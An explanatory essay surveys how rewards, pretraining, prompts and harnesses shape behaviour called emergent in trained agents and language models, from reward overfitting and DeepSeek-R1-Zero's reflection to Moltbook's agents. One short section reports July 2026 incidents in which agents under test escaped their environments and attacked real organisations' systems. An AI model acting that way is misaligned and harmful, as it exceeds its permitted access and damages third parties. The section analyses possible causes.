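### Rewards that suit one learner

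Booth and colleagues also looked for a less visible effect of tuning, which they call overfitting the reward. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that works mainly for that algorithm.

They first tested for it without human designers. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by the agents' true scores, then changed a setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor. The learning-rate result is clearer evidence, because a new discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it could in the corridor with the loose box.

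Comparing algorithms gave similar results. For 107 rewards that the experts wrote during the study, the correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other pairs. PPO and A2C both did better with the plain reward than with any of the experts' shaped rewards.

One of the experts' rewards, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], produced the largest difference between DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and A2C. Agents trained with DDQN scored 232,055 in total over training, while those trained with A2C scored 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap shrank, as one would expect after picking the most extreme case out of many, but remained large.

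Booth and colleagues tested whether the experts themselves had overfitted by retraining agents with every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of the expert's discarded rewards beat it by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure.

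This is a fairly generous definition of overfitting. A difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes is four steps per episode out of 200, and an expert comparing four rewards and three algorithms has several chances to exceed it. The test also leaves out the algorithm settings the expert had chosen, so it doesn't show directly that the final reward suited those settings better. An expert may have dropped a good reward after one unlucky run. The 68% therefore supports the claim that experts often discard rewards that would work well elsewhere more than the claim that they fit rewards closely to one learner. The experiments without human designers are stronger evidence for the second claim.

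Overfitting matters for ablations because researchers usually choose the reward with the whole system in place. If they then remove part of the learning algorithm and the agent gets worse, that part may have been useful, or the reward may have suited the original algorithm. Mania and colleagues had a similar problem when random search with the benchmark's survival bonus produced humanoids that stood still. To make comparisons fairer, Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

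### Languages that agents invent

Researchers who study emergent language have discussed the effect of shaping more openly than most. They give agents a message channel with no agreed meanings, reward them for a joint task, and examine the code that develops. Because they want to explain the language, a reward that influences it can spoil the experiment even if it helps the agents learn.

In *Shaped Rewards Bias Emergent Language* (2021), Boldt and colleagues argue that emergent behaviour should follow from the basic properties of a system, so a reward designed to guide learning undermines the claim that a language emerged. They report that in a simple navigation game, where one agent guides another, shaping changed the meanings of the messages and how evenly the agents used them, and could hide the effects of other features of the environment.

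In *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022), a sender observed a receiver's position and sent it a single word. The receiver started at a random point in a circle and had to reach a smaller region at the centre. The agents earned reward for arriving and also for moving towards the centre. The second reward makes knowing which way to go immediately useful, so it probably encourages words for directions. If such words appeared, researchers would have to train the agents without the second reward to find out whether the reward for arriving was enough to produce them.

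The paper measured how evenly the agents used their words with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of messages that use word i. Four words in equal use have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them accounts for 85% of messages and the others for 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85.

In one version of the game, every episode ended immediately with a reward of 1, whatever the agents did. Longer training and higher learning rates still correlated with lower entropy (rank correlations of −0.81 and −0.74), although the reward did not favour a small vocabulary. Boldt and Mortensen argue that training makes common words more common because every word that comes up earns a reward. A researcher who saw a small vocabulary develop in a real task could easily mistake this effect of the learning algorithm for an effect of the task.

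Experts may disagree about what follows from a reward even when they can all read it. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* studied the length of agents' messages. Its title refers to agents using long messages for common inputs, the reverse of the usual pattern in human languages. According to NeurIPS's published assessment of the paper (2019), the reviewers disagreed about how surprising the finding was, and one believed it followed directly from the reward structure.

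Designers who avoid shaped rewards can still influence behaviour through the environment. Unger and Bruni (2020) found that two agents in a grid world could develop a way to communicate without a specialised learning method if the researchers provided "proper environmental incentives". By lengthening the interval between messages, the researchers encouraged more abstract meanings without adding any reward for them.

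*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares adding extra rewards with changing the training environment. Its agents earned 100 points whenever they completed a task and had to keep learning without being returned to a starting state. Some also received extra rewards, such as points for getting closer to the goal, while others trained in an environment that people had changed to make learning easier. The agents trained in the changed environment did better on every task in the original environment.

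In *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* (2022), Boldt and Mortensen leave open which features of an experiment make a language truly emergent rather than constrained or planned in advance. They consider this a philosophical question outside the usual work of machine learning and computational linguistics.

### When a language model writes the reward

A program can also take over the trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), people give a language model a description of the task, the environment's code and an initial prompt. They also supply a fitness function, which scores how well a trained agent does the task. The model writes several reward functions as code, and the system scores the agents trained with each one. The system then adds information about the best reward function and its results to the prompt, and the model tries again. After a set number of rounds, the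 system returns the reward function with the highest score.

With five rounds of 16 rewards each, for example, such a search would try 80 rewards, about 20 times as many as the average expert tried in Booth and colleagues' study. It would still be trial and error, and the chosen reward could still suit mainly the algorithm used to train the agents during the search.

In this arrangement, the language model writes the reward formula, probably drawing on code that people wrote for similar tasks. People decide what counts as success by writing the fitness function used to test that reward. If the trained agent moves in an unexpected way, researchers still have to read the generated code, because the model may have added a term that rewards exactly that movement.

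Later methods let the reward change during training. In *LaGEA* (2025), a model that interprets images and text gives feedback to a robot arm, and the learner receives

r = r_task + mρr̃,

where r̃ is the reward based on the feedback and ρ is its weight. The factor m is 1 when the task reward is negative, which marks a failure, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failed step has a task reward of −1 and r̃ is 0.6. With a weight of 0.8 early in training, the total is −0.52. Once the weight has fallen to 0.05, it is −0.97. The finished agent therefore trains on almost nothing but the task reward, yet it may keep habits that it learned from the feedback.

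Devidze describes a related method in which an expert adapts the reward to the agent's current policy, so agents that start with different policies can receive different rewards for the same task. In both methods, a formula that describes the reward only at the end of training leaves out much of the guidance.

### Is this only ordinary engineering?

Evidence of tuning doesn't show that the designer supplied the solution. For most of the rewards in the locomotion experiments, adjusting a few numbers doesn't tell a walker how to move its legs. Even a designer who knows that a walker should jump may not know which joint forces would make it jump, so training has to find them. In the grid, the agents could learn from the plain reward without the experts' shaping, which was often harmful.

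The reply is weaker when the claim is that a behaviour appeared without anyone aiming for it. In the two-laboratory example, training produced the leg movements in both cases, but only the first laboratory could say that it had not selected for jumping. A reward formula doesn't contain the information readers would need to tell the two cases apart.

| What the researchers could publish | What it would help to settle |
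|---|---|
| Every reward they tried, with the behaviour that followed | Whether the behaviour appeared under most rewards or only under the one they kept |
| The reason for each change | Whether they were aiming for this behaviour or correcting some other fault |
| Results with the plain task reward | Whether the behaviour needed shaping |
| Results with new seeds and another algorithm, after fixing the reward | Whether the reward suits only one learner |
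| Earlier versions of the environment | Whether they did the same kind of tuning there |

Some researchers say what they were aiming for. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) used an automatic search over training settings to produce languages as similar as possible to human ones. Readers know that the search targeted this resemblance, so they won't mistake it for something that agents develop under any settings. The result still shows what agents can develop when people choose the settings for that purpose.

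A full record of the rewards tried is harder to obtain when researchers borrow a reward from an earlier project, as Heess and colleagues did, because their own notes don't cover the earlier researchers' attempts. The record is much easier to keep with an automated search like Eureka's, which can save every reward and score as it runs.

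## What do pretraining, prompts and software add when the agent is a language model?

A language model learns a great deal before it receives any reward, so even a complete record of the rewards that people tried would not show where its behaviour came from. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and the result is called a base model. AlphaZero began with random moves, the rules and a search procedure, but a base model already imitates people who explain, argue and correct their mistakes.

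The terms of reinforcement learning still apply when the agent is a language model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the question and everything the model has written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. People also supply a prompt, the text they put in front of the model, and often a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A model may check its answer because a reward favoured checking, because it picked up the habit from its pretraining text, because someone requested a check in the prompt, or because the harness sent the answer back for review.

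### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To make it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples first, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

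The model's reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or, for programming tasks, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between two markers. Neither part depended on what the reasoning contained, how long it was or whether the model checked it.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a relative of PPO that does without a critic. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the others:

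A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and only accuracy counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can help, just as the walker had to clear an obstacle now and then by chance.

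On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. In one answer, an intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", and went back over the problem. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. They write that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically".

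The reward formula supports part of this claim, since it has no term for reflection. But people had encouraged long reasoning in other ways. They instructed the model in the prompt to think before answering, and the format reward favoured a separate passage of reasoning.

At step 8,200 of 10,400 in training, the researchers also doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The timing doesn't prove that the new limit caused the change, but it does make it hard to accept their statement that the increase in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

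Guo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that pretraining played a role. They say the base model had seen a large amount of written-out reasoning, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, which nobody had asked it to do either. They suggest this happened because most of its pretraining text was in those two languages. If pretraining is a likely source of the language mixing, it is also a likely source of the reflection.

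### Did the base model already reflect?

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving 500 competition questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. To detect self-reflection, they searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", had another language model judge the answers, and combined the results to reduce false positives. Nearly all the base models showed some self-reflection. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

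R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, so reinforcement learning made reflection more common but did not introduce it. Liu and colleagues also took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is going badly, and reflection may also have helped it explore during training.

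Liu and colleagues also questioned whether longer answers indicate better reasoning. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, both have an A of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a push of −0.01, and each token in the long one only −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and for correct answers it favours the short ones. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, a small model scored about as well but its wrong answers were much shorter.

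This bias is a weaker explanation for R1-Zero. On Liu and colleagues' questions, its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters and its wrong answers 8,206, compared with 621 and 1,039 for the base model. Both grew about eightfold, but the bias should have lengthened only the wrong ones. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also does not show the division by length.

If answers grew eightfold and the count of reflective words only five- to sevenfold, the model may have used such words no more often per line than before. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different questions. But longer answers don't explain the rise of "wait", which was almost absent at first.

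*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two small language models trained with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 29 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (5 × 7 − 2 × 3). Alibaba's Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy, while Meta's Llama model, of similar size, reached about 30%. Before training, the Qwen model already tended to verify its results, backtrack from dead ends, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, which the Llama model rarely did. This difference alone doesn't show that the habits matter, so the researchers also added them to the Llama model.

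Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, after which it improved about as much as the Qwen model. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' counts because the researchers changed the starting habits and kept the reward and the game the same. But it comes from one narrow task, and the researchers expect different tasks to favour different habits.

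### The same training on different base models

Liu and colleagues similarly varied pretraining. They applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of a small Llama model, two of which had received extra pretraining on mathematics. The scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama base model | 3.3% | 6.8% |
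| With extra mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With question-and-answer text as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The third model started with the lowest score and ended with the highest. A model with a low score before training may therefore have a lot of knowledge that doesn't yet appear in its answers to a particular prompt.

The prompt can also make the benefit of reinforcement learning look larger. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 7.9% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used, 24.2% with Qwen's own format, and 33.1% with only the question. Reinforcement learning brought all three to around 40% when the training questions were suitable. That is a gain of about 32 percentage points over the DeepSeek format but only about 7 over the bare question, so much of the apparent gain came from undoing the damage done by an unfamiliar prompt.

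### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its accuracy on 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by about 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, about 24 when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong solution, and about 21 when they rewarded answers at random. The wrong-answer and random rewards often did nothing for Llama or OLMo models.

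A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model already often reasoned by writing computer code, although it had no way to run it, and that it was more accurate when it reasoned this way. Code appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, even with false rewards.

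Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule that GRPO shares with PPO. The rule limits some updates more than others, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already writes most often. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because an answer's reward minus the group's average is as likely to be positive as negative. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably. In this case, a detail of the learning algorithm strengthened existing habits, pretraining had supplied a useful one, and the reward contributed nothing.

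The prompt may also be part of the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen model scored 50.6% on 500 problems when given its own prompt format and 69.0% when given only the question. Removing the format raised the score by about 18 points without any training, nearly as much as the random reward did. The two groups used different settings, so the gains may have had different causes. Still, the result suggests that researchers should find a model's best prompt before they credit an improvement to training.

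Correct rewards still did best on Qwen, and they mattered more for models without a useful habit for training to strengthen. It therefore goes too far to conclude from these results, as some do, that the reward doesn't matter when the agent is a language model. The experiment is better evidence against testing a new method on only one family of models, as many researchers had been doing with Qwen.

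### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Even if the individual habits come from pretraining, reinforcement learning might combine them to solve problems that the base model never could. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that can solve problems but rarely does has a low pass@1 and a high pass@100.

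Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 40%, compared with 3.5% for the base model. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

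Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models more efficient at reaching solutions they could already find, and in some cases narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers could widen that range.

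A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of those problems. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

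The main reply came from researchers at Nvidia, who suspected that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and smaller or absent where it was already good.

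The two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues studied mostly familiar kinds of problem, which were probably common in the base models' pretraining data, while *ProRL* included puzzles that were probably less common there. The comparison with a pure base model is imperfect, because Nvidia's starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. *ProRL* is good evidence that long training can extend the range of problems a particular model can solve, but it doesn't show how much of that extension depended on the earlier training on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

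It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gave the strongest models of late 2026 new abilities or only brought out what pretraining put in. Pass@k comparisons and false-reward experiments need access to the base model, which companies such as OpenAI don't give outsiders for their leading systems. The evidence is not enough to support either claim about reinforcement learning in general.

### One model, two harnesses

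A harness can change a score by more than many training methods do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context, meaning the text and images available to it at each step.

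The gap of about 37 percentage points is good evidence that the software around the model strongly affects how well the model plays. It does not reflect progress over time, because the foundation published both scores on the same day. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is a fair description of the model with OpenAI's features but not with the standard harness.

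Managing the context helps only a model that can learn from what it keeps in view, so the gap does not show that the harness solved the games, or that 37 points belong to the harness and 63 to the model. Measuring the harness's own contribution would require testing it with other models. If a weak model rose from, say, 10% to 60%, the harness would account for much of the performance with any model. If it rose only from 10% to 12%, the harness would mainly be letting a capable model use abilities it already had.

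The standard score may also understate what Astra learned. If OpenAI trained the model with its own context features, the standard harness could lower its score by removing features it learned to rely on, much as DeepSeek's prompt format lowered the scores of Qwen models. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the higher score better indicates what customers using OpenAI's software can expect.

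### A social network for agents

Only AI agents were supposed to post on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. Most ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Nobody had trained these agents to use the site, so if the behaviour was spontaneous, it had to come from their pretraining, their instructions and one another.

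Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from that of the people behind them. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how regular each account's posts were with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

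Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17 and 1 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.6. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

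Li then traced six widely reported stories to the first account that posted about each. Li also compared how common each subject was before and after a security breach forced the site offline for a time. People had to reconnect their agents afterwards.

| Story | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the subject's share of posts after the shutdown | Li's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
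| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear | 7.2-fold | People |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | The site's own instructions |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. But the fall after the shutdown is weak evidence that people were responsible, because a passing fad would produce a similar fall. Talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, also fell more than talk of consciousness.

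The timing measure can also misclassify agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts, unprompted, on a random half of those occasions has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of those occasions to count as autonomous. The shutdown could distort the figures too. An account with twelve posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, has a CoV of 1.5 and would count as human-influenced if the calculation included that gap.

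Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent was deciding for itself. Li's autonomous accounts typically posted about 11 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day. Some were probably running on faster timers that people had set, or posting several times per visit.

Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In one passage, human-influenced accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In another, agents on a schedule resumed before their human operators did. Since a person had to reconnect every agent, an early return may mostly reflect how closely the agent's owner was watching. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable.

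Other evidence supports the broader conclusion better. According to Li, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Four accounts, which often commented within seconds of one another, wrote about a third of the comments in Li's main sample. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

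Even a Moltbook agent that nobody was prompting would have had instructions, because the file that Moltbook supplied to agents included the suggestion to "start a discussion about AI/agent life". That suggestion and the many stories about conscious machines in pretraining text could lead an agent to post about machine consciousness without anyone intending a hoax.

### What the agents did to one another

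In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined whether the agents influenced one another, which matters more for claims about an emergent society than who wrote the first post. They represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and tracked how these changed over time. The average subject of discussion settled quickly, but individual posts remained varied, and agents barely adjusted to feedback or to those they talked with. No lasting leaders appeared. They suggest that an agent's underlying model or initial prompt determined how its posts developed.

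*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more social behaviour. Agents posted more after their most popular post, and some objected when automated cryptocurrency messages flooded the site. Of 886 posts in other communities that discussed the messages, 305 were complaints. But conversation was shallow, and only 2.9% of pairs of agents commented on each other's posts.

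The two studies partly measured different things, since an agent can post more often after getting upvotes without changing what it writes about. The evidence that upvotes encourage posting could also reflect timing, because an agent whose most popular post happened to come early will have written most of its posts afterwards regardless. Both studies assume that no people took part in the conversations. If people were prompting many of the accounts, some of the response to upvotes may have been theirs.

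Feng and colleagues also compared the agents' public self-descriptions with what they wrote. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of randomly matched pairs would exceed, and 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded it. The descriptions therefore predicted very little about the posts, which weakens the idea that an agent's stated personality drove its behaviour. However, the owners' hidden instructions may have mattered more than the public descriptions.

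In a further experiment, Brach and colleagues trained a language model on posts written by agents on Moltbook, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit, where most users are people, lowered the score to 21.4%. Most of the fall therefore came from something the two collections share, perhaps the informal style of online discussion. Without the Reddit comparison, the whole fall could have been wrongly attributed to the agents' writing.

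### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

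One kind of explanation is that the tests were misconfigured, so agents trained to complete difficult tasks could get out of an environment that should have been closed. The other is that training had left the agents inclined to pursue a goal beyond what the testers intended, much as the CoinRun agents kept running to the right when the coin was elsewhere. Both can be true of the same incident, because a fault in the test explains how the agents could reach real systems but not why they attacked them.

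## How should a claim of emergence be tested and worded?

Calling the attack on Hugging Face emergent would not explain why the agents attacked. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that researchers often use the word in place of an explanation. They write that a programmer prepares to work overtime debugging when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, but researchers may record unexpected behaviour in a society of simulated creatures as emergent without looking for the cause.

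Researchers in artificial life try to build lifelike behaviour in programs, robots and chemical systems. Gershenson notes in *Emergence in artificial life* that emergence still has no agreed definition. People who train agents have the same problem, but they can borrow two fairly precise proposals, one based on surprise and one that does not depend on it.

### Design, observation and surprise

Ronald and colleagues modelled their test on Turing's, which avoids defining intelligence and relies on whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Their test has three conditions. The designer must have built the system by describing local interactions between its parts. An observer who knows the design in full must describe the system's overall behaviour in a different language from the designer's. The link between the two descriptions must not be obvious to the observer, who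 is therefore surprised.

The observer knows the design, so surprise that comes only from ignorance doesn't count. Ronald and colleagues add that people are easily surprised, so the verdict depends on how hard it is to connect the two descriptions and whether the surprise lasts. They applied the test to four cases.

| System | What the designer described | What the observer sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
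| Simulated wasps | A table of where to place a brick, given the bricks nearby | Nests with an architecture much like that of real ones | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | Turn one way on black cells and the other way on white ones, and repaint each cell | After thousands of moves, a "highway" that repeats the same pattern forever | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Keep your distance, match your neighbours' heading, stay near them | A flock that parts round an obstacle and rejoins | Emergent in 1987, but arguably no longer |
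| Mobile robot | Avoid obstacles, seek walls | The robot follows the wall | Not emergent |

The verdict on flocking shows a weakness of the test. The rules for the birds haven't changed since 1987, but people have used them so widely in computer graphics that the flocking no longer surprises anyone. Ronald and colleagues accept that the diagnosis depends on how much the observer knows, so two people can agree on everything the system does and still disagree about whether its behaviour is emergent.

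Luc Steels, who had described the robot, called its wall-following emergent because the robot never senses or uses the fact that it is keeping an equal distance from the wall. In his view, a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires a category that is not needed to describe the parts. Ronald and colleagues agree that the behaviour and the parts are described in different languages. But they find wall-following unsurprising, and therefore not emergent, because anyone who knows that the robot seeks walls and avoids obstacles can readily work out that it will follow walls.

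Steels's definition has the advantage of not depending on anyone's feelings, but trained agents satisfy it very easily. A policy network consists of numerical weights, none of which represents a movement such as a jump, so almost any learned movement would count as emergent, including one that the reward function describes in detail.

To make surprise easier to check, Ronald and colleagues also suggest that an author who thinks of emergence as a departure from what an observer expected should write down her expectations before diagnosing it. The test would then consist of design, expectations, observation and surprise. This is good advice for anyone who trains agents, because a researcher who has already watched a walker jump can't reliably tell whether she would have predicted it.

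Two years later, in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the test to robots whose behaviour comes from an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm scores many variants of a robot's controller with a fitness function, which serves as a reward, and breeds new variants from the best. Ronald and Sipper judged the robots' behaviour emergent, but noted in passing that people usually write the fitness function in the language of observation.

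That remark matters for assigning credit, because someone who writes "follow the wall" into a fitness function has already described the behaviour, and only how the robot manages it can still surprise her. Before applying the test to a trained agent, one should therefore check which words used to describe its behaviour also appear in the reward. For example, "lifts its feet" appears in the reward of Seo and colleagues' humanoid, but "jumps" does not appear in that of Heess and colleagues' walker.

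### Emergence without an observer

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines a large-scale feature of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the outside conditions, including the starting state, and the rules for the system's parts, but only by simulation. This means working through the system's steps one by one, without a formula that skips ahead. The definition does not depend on whether anyone finds the feature surprising.

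His main example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five cells, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, within an area of 51 by 109 cells.

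For contrast, Bedau's later paper describes a rule that makes every cell alive at the next step, whatever came before. Anyone can predict the grid after a million steps, so its behaviour is not weakly emergent.

Bedau's criterion for weak emergence depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists, even if nobody has found it. He describes a simulated population of creatures whose mutation rate can evolve. Earlier experiments had suggested that the rate would move towards a narrow band, and it did. Bedau still counts the result as weakly emergent because nobody could have derived it from the rules for individual creatures without a simulation. Under the surprise test, the successful prediction would count against calling the result emergent.

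In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau sets aside the view of Ronald and colleagues because it depends on an observer's subjective surprise. In his account, a feature isn't weakly emergent if a short-cut derivation exists, even if nobody ever discovers it. But he allows for degrees, with a slightly weaker sort of emergence covering features that one could derive without simulation in principle but has to simulate in practice.

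In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that an emergent feature must be compressible as well as require simulation to derive. A feature is compressible if a description much shorter than the raw data can capture it. This would rule out the exact angle of a walker's left knee at step 7,312, which may be impossible to derive without a simulation but which nobody would call emergent. The walker's jumping is compressible, because "it jumps whenever it reaches a hurdle" summarises thousands of such angles in a few words.

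### A jump and a ride on a box

The two proposals lead to different conclusions about the best-known cases. An observer who knows the walker's design knows that hurdles block the course and that the reward is mainly for forward speed. If the walker learns to get past the hurdles, it will presumably go over them. By the standard Ronald and colleagues applied to wall-following, the jump probably fails the surprise test, although the leg movements might pass it.

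The jump probably counts as weakly emergent, because nobody can work out from the formulas whether a given training run will end with a walker that jumps, stands in front of the hurdle or gets stuck in a poor gait. One can argue without a simulation that a very good policy would have to jump, but training does not always find one.

Box surfing clearly passed the surprise test in 2019, since the researchers knew their own design and expected play to stop developing before the seekers learned to surf. It would have more trouble passing today because, like flocking, it has become familiar. Anyone who has read that the movement force works off the ground, and that an agent can grab a box while standing on it, can explain surfing in one sentence. A researcher who built a new arena with the same two rules would be watching for it.

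Under Bedau's definition, the verdict on surfing can't change in this way, but it depends on which claim one is testing. The possibility of surfing follows from the two rules in a couple of steps, so it isn't weakly emergent. But people could apparently discover only by running the training that two teams learning from each other would find surfing, after about 380 million episodes, though nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Bedau's weaker version, for features that one has to simulate in practice, is easier to defend.

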